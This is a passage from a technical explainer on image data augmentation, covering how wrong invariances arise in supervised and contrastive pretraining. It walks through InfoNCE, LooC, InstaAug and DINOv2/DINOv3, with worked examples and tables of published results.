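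The problem is more serious when limes are present but rare. A flexible network can memorise the few limes and still label green lemons "lemon", so its training loss stays close to zero and a method that relies on that loss cannot detect the error. The bias theorem of Balestriero and colleagues describes this situation, in which the network fits every mislabelled copy perfectly and is therefore wrong on all of them.

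Ranges that are too narrow can also reinforce themselves. A network that has seen only upright objects will do badly on rotated ones, even if rotation doesn't change the label. The high loss on rotated copies makes the method narrow the range of rotations, so the network never gets the examples that would have taught it to handle them. This may be why Augerino's colour ranges on RawFooT often stayed near their starting values, although Miao and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a shared range. InstaAug's lower bound on entropy prevents its augmentation from collapsing altogether, but it doesn't ensure that the right images get the more varied transformations.

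Crops that the module chose for a ResNet-50 also helped a ResNet-18 and the very different XCiT, which is some evidence that the module learned more than the quirks of one network. But all three classifiers learned from ImageNet labels, so they could share the same mistakes.

Held-out images provide a more independent test. Christensen and colleagues transform 1,000 of them and measure how far accuracy falls. They leave out the training images because the network is already learning from augmented versions of them, and memorised images could hide the drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 90% on the original images and 81% after a certain rotation, the ratio is 0.9, and they choose each operation's maximum strength so that this ratio reaches a target. But accuracy falls both when a rotation changes the true label and when the network hasn't learned to handle it, so the ratio can't distinguish a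 wrong invariance from a correct one the network hasn't learned.

AutoAugment, AdaAug and MetaAugment avoid that ambiguity by measuring performance on unaltered held-out images, whose labels are as reliable as the dataset itself. A transformation that teaches the network to call limes lemons then lowers the score if the held-out set contains enough limes. But the augmentation of a single training image has almost no measurable effect on that score, so these methods have to pool evidence across many images and can learn only coarse rules about which images to treat differently. A held-out set of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images contains about ten per class, too few to show reliably that a colour change harms one class, let alone one image.

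## What changes when there are no labels?

Contrastive pretraining makes two augmented copies of each unlabelled image and trains a network to give those copies similar outputs, and copies of different images dissimilar ones. A developer then reuses the network for a task such as recognising flowers, with only a modest number of labelled examples. In supervised training, labels define the right answer and augmentation adds variety, but in contrastive pretraining the augmentation itself defines which images count as the same.

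### The contrastive loss

The most common loss is InfoNCE. The network turns each picture into a vector of length 1, and the dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity. Let q be the output for one copy of an image, k⁺ the output for the other copy, and k⁻ the outputs for copies of other images. The loss for q is

−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other images and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the matching copy out of a line-up.

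Suppose there are only two photographs, of flowers with the same shape, one yellow and one purple, and τ = 0.5. One network encodes colour and gives yellow and purple flowers perpendicular vectors, with a similarity of 0. Another ignores colour and gives every picture the same vector, with a similarity of 1. Random recolouring makes each copy yellow or purple with equal probability. The table gives the average loss.

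| Network | No recolouring | Random recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes colour | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Ignores colour | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without recolouring, the first network finds the matching copy easily. With recolouring, colour misleads it. The loss is highest, at 2.13, when the two copies of one flower get different colours and the other flower happens to match the first copy's colour. Ignoring colour now works better, although the photographs are the same.

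Researchers usually evaluate a pretrained network by freezing it and training a new linear layer for the later task, and that layer can't recover colour information the network has discarded.

### Why the mistake is hard to notice

In supervised training, a wrong augmentation is often detectable because some copies have conflicting labels or accuracy on held-out images falls. In the flower example, the pretraining loss is lower for the network that has discarded the useful information, so watching the loss would not reveal the problem.

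Whether an invariance is correct also depends on the target function, and pretraining without labels has none. Invariance to colour is correct if the later task is to tell flowers from trees, but incorrect if it is to tell the yellow species from the purple one. The same pretrained network may have to serve both tasks. The error appears only when somebody tries the later task, as with the iNaturalist class that supervised pretraining with strong crops had damaged.

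Most contrastive methods use a similar list of augmentations, namely crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, point out that researchers settled on this list largely because it works well for recognising objects in ImageNet. According to *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), SimCLR, an influential contrastive method, was more accurate with its default list than with five variations on it, including versions with added rotation, noise or blanked-out patches. This supports keeping the list for similar benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the list suits medical scans or identifying bird species.

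Removing the colour changes can also lower accuracy. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by their mix of colours and learn little about the objects. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which SimCLR lost 27.6 points of ImageNet accuracy when random resized crop was the only augmentation left. BYOL, a related method that doesn't push different images apart, lost 13.1 points.

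### Which pairs work best?

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose that the two copies should share all the information the later task needs and as little else as possible. If v₁ and v₂ are the copies of an image x, y is the label in the later task and I is mutual information, the best pair minimises

I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y).

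The label y appears in the condition, so we cannot use the rule to choose a pair until we specify the task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes a similar result that derives the best augmentation from the desired representation.

Tian and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits drifting across a background photograph to show how much the choice of views matters. One view was a short clip. The other was a single image that shared only certain properties with a later frame, such as the digit or its position. They then froze the network and trained linear layers for three tasks. Two of these are classification tasks with ten classes each, so guessing gives an error of about 90%.

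| What the two views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| (Supervised training) | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

A network whose views shared only the digit learned almost nothing about the background, and vice versa. In the row for all three, the views also shared the digit, but the network learned mainly the background, which was enough to match the pairs. So preserving a property in both views doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it. Augmentations that destroy an easy clue can force the network to learn a harder one.

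Tian and colleagues found a compromise for ordinary photographs too, with ImageNet accuracy rising and then falling as they strengthened crops or colour changes. Accuracy was highest when the smallest allowed crop covered 20% of the picture. With a stronger mixture of augmentations, a ResNet-50 reached 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. They used ImageNet's labels to find these optima, so the best settings could differ for another task.

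### Which invariances help which tasks?

Ericsson and Gouk trained three networks on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method. One used the full standard set of augmentations, one used only crops and flips, and one used only colour changes, greyscale and blur. The table gives accuracy, from 0 to 1, for CIFAR-10 and Flowers. For the other two tasks, locating points on faces and joints on bodies, it gives R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

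| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Face points | Body joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Crops and flips | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Colour changes and blur | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Outputs of all three joined | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| None (random weights) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Locating points on a face requires information about position, which crops and flips teach the network to discard. The network trained without them scored 0.68, well above the network trained with the standard augmentations.

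On Flowers, the network trained only on colour changes did no better than random weights. This doesn't prove that colour invariance ruins flower recognition, because that network also trained without crops. The two copies of each image had exactly the same layout, so the network could match them without learning much about objects. The standard network also trained on colour changes, and it beat the network trained only on crops and flips. In a cleaner test, Ericsson and Gouk used computer-generated scenes and tried to recover an object's colour from each network's output. R² was 0.93 for the network trained with crops and flips and 0.56 for the one trained with colour changes and blur. For the spotlight's colour, the values were 0.91 and 0.22.

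Networks can also become partly invariant to transformations not used in training. None of the networks was trained on rotated images, but the average similarity between the outputs for an image and its rotated copy was 0.70 after training with crops and flips, 0.45 with the standard list and 0.09 with colour changes and blur. A developer therefore can't infer a network's invariances from its list of augmentations.

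Joining the outputs of the three networks gave good results on every task, but it requires running all three. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because joining three networks that were all trained on the standard list gave 0.52 on face points, compared with 0.65 for the mixture.

### A separate output space for each augmentation

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep different kinds of information within one network. Their method, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), adds several small output branches to a shared network. One branch learns to ignore every augmentation, while each of the others learns to ignore all but one.

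With rotation and colour as the two augmentations, a training step for one image goes as follows.

1. Make a query copy, for example turned by 90 degrees and reddened.
2. Make a copy with a new random rotation and a new random colour.
3. Make a copy that keeps the 90-degree turn but has a new colour.
4. Make a copy that keeps the red tint but has a new rotation.
5. In the branch that ignores everything, pull the query towards copy 2 and push it away from other images.
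6. In the rotation branch, pull the query towards copy 3, and push it away from copies 2 and 4 as well as from other images. In the colour branch, do the same with copy 4 as the match.

The rotation branch can tell copy 3 from copies 2 and 4 only by encoding the angle, so the shared network has to keep that information. The total loss is the average of the branches' losses. For later tasks, LooC uses the output of the shared network, and a variant called LooC++ joins the outputs of all the branches.

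Xiao and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes with two later tasks, recognising the object and identifying which of four quarter turns the program had applied to the picture. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on the second task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | Quarter turn | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo with the same random rotation for both copies | 45.5 | 78.1 |
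| LooC with random rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation to ordinary contrastive training removed much of the network's ability to detect which way is up, while LooC preserved it. Giving both copies of an image the same rotation barely helped, although the loss then did not favour rotation invariance. This may be because all orientations were equally common in training, so the network had little opportunity to learn what upright pictures look like.

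On iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 species, MoCo scored 36.2%, LooC 44.0% and LooC++ 46.1%, but this MoCo network was trained without rotation. When Xiao and colleagues trained both methods with colour, rotation and texture changes, MoCo scored 39.5% and LooC 41.7%. When they also added several branches to MoCo, it scored 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for LooC++. The separate spaces therefore account for 2 to 3 points of the gain, and the rest comes from extra augmentation and extra branches.

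The branches seem to hold different information. When Xiao and colleagues joined the colour branch of LooC++ to the fully invariant branch, accuracy on species rose from 38.5% to 42.9%. Some of that gain could come from the longer output vector. But on ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, joining the rotation branch raised accuracy from 48.0% to 52.6%, while joining the texture branch lowered it to 44.1%.

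LooC postpones the choice of invariance until there are labels, since the linear layer for each later task can put weight on the branches useful for that task. The programmer still has to list the augmentations in advance, and any augmentation without its own branch, such as cropping in these experiments, still trains the network to discard information.

### What replaces the label in InstaAug?

Without labels, InstaAug can't use a classification loss to detect when a transformation goes too far, so Miao and colleagues use the contrastive loss instead. The module draws two transformations for each image, and the entropy bounds stay in place.

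Miao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of cattle on grass. Random crops may produce one copy that shows only a cow and another that shows only grass, and minimizing the loss then makes their representations more similar. A module that can avoid such pairs gets a lower loss. The table gives the accuracy of a linear layer on Tiny ImageNet after pretraining with SimCLR.

| Crops during pretraining | Accuracy (%) |
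|---|---|
| Random | 51.63 |
| One learned distribution for all images | 54.20 |
| InstaAug | 55.05 |

Learning the crops added 2.6 points, and adapting them to each image added another 0.85. The module used larger crops for larger objects, although it had no object labels.

However, the contrastive loss is low if the two copies are recognisably from the same photograph, even if they no longer appear to belong to the same class. Suppose the module could recolour a lemon green. If the shape of the fruit and the table behind it still identify the photograph, the loss stays low even though the picture now looks like a lime. This experiment used only crops, and a crop that removes the object tends to make the photograph unrecognisable too, so it doesn't test augmentations that change the apparent class but leave the photograph recognisable.

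Tian and colleagues ran into a related problem when they learned pairs of views without labels. They trained a small network to recode the colours of each image and split the result into two views with as little in common as possible, while two other networks tried to match the views. The results varied widely between runs, and the recoding often removed too much information. For images in the usual red, green and blue channels, the learned views gave 82.4% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, with a variation of 3.2 points, against 81.5% for the original channels. Using labels for 5,000 of the 105,000 images to penalise views that lost information about the class raised accuracy to 86.0% and cut the variation to 0.6 points.

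### Does scale remove the problem?

Larger datasets reduce the need for hand-designed colour changes, but they leave two other choices in place, the crops and the images themselves.

The main evidence on colour comes from Moutakanni and colleagues, who studied DINOv2, a label-free method from Meta. In DINOv2, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on a different crop of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also predicts the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. Although DINOv2 doesn't use the InfoNCE loss, its augmentations also determine which pictures must get matching outputs.

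Moutakanni and colleagues compared four augmentation recipes. "Original" takes random resized crops of each image and applies separate random colour changes, blur and flips to each crop. "Shared" applies the same random changes to all crops of one image, which adds variety without training the network to ignore the changes. "Crop and resize" uses only random resized crops, and "crop" also fixes the zoom. The table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on 142 million images. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and higher scores are better.

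| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy (%) | iNaturalist 2018 accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 |

On ImageNet, the gap between "original" and "shared" shrank from 1.3 points with about a million training images to 0.4 with 142 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mostly by enlarging the dataset, and that the invariance it teaches is secondary. The "shared" network was less invariant than "original". The average similarity between augmented copies of an image was 0.69 for "original", 0.64 for "shared" and 0.56 for "crop".

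They also explain part of the large drops in accuracy in earlier work. With only crops and resizing on the smallest dataset, accuracy was 49.6% with training settings designed for large datasets and 78.7% with settings suited to the small one, so much of the drop blamed on missing augmentation came from poor tuning. But they tested only one method, and the gap between the original recipe and the best recipe without colour changes grew with network size, from 0.6 points for the smallest network to 1.5 for the largest.

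Whether the hand-designed changes hurt accuracy at this scale depends on the task. Moutakanni and colleagues tested ten datasets that nobody had used to tune DINOv2, including satellite pictures, chest X-rays, traffic signs and logos. The "crop" recipe beat the original on eight of them, mostly by less than 2 points. Traffic signs improved most, from 80.3% to 85.1%. Colour invariance can't be the main reason for that gain, because "crop and resize" also had no colour changes and scored only 76.3%. On iNaturalist, where species often differ in colour, removing the colour changes lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

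Even the "crop" recipe depends on cropping. Its small crops are 98 by 98 pixels, about 15% of the area of a 256 by 256 picture, so the network still has to match a patch of grass with the cow standing on it. Methods that only predict hidden parts of an image don't require this matching, but their frozen features have performed worse. On ImageNet, the "crop" network scored 84.0% after training on a 22,000-class version of the dataset, while I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions, scored 71.3% with a larger network and the same data.

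Newer models have kept the crops. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters on a collection that includes 1.7 billion web images, taking two large and eight small crops of each image. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the small crops in DINOv3's public recipe for ImageNet cover between 5% and 32% of the image.

At this scale, the choice of images can matter more than the choice of colour changes. Siméoni and colleagues selected their web images from 17 billion Instagram images, partly by balancing visual concepts. In shorter training runs, the raw pool gave 70.1% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021 and their selected dataset gave 87.0%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. They also included images that resemble existing datasets relevant to later tasks. An assumption about those tasks is therefore made when selecting the data,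 where previously it was made when choosing the augmentations.

Some information remains hard to learn without labels. On a set of logos, DINOv3 scored 86.3%, while a model trained on pairs of images and text scored 99.0%. On traffic signs, the scores were 87.5% and 94.8%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of text in DINOv3's training, which makes it harder to learn what written characters mean.

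Fields with smaller datasets still borrow the standard augmentations. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) pretrained on microscope images using crops, mirroring, brightness and contrast changes, blur and partial inversion of the brightness scale. In the final training stage, which used labels, strong changes lowered accuracy, and the recipe kept only brightness changes of up to 5% and image inversion. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) started with the ImageNet recipe, including colour changes, for street photographs and later adapted the cropping to their fixed, wide format. *Stylistic-STORM* (2026) warns that invariance becomes counterproductive when colour, orientation or texture carries the signal.
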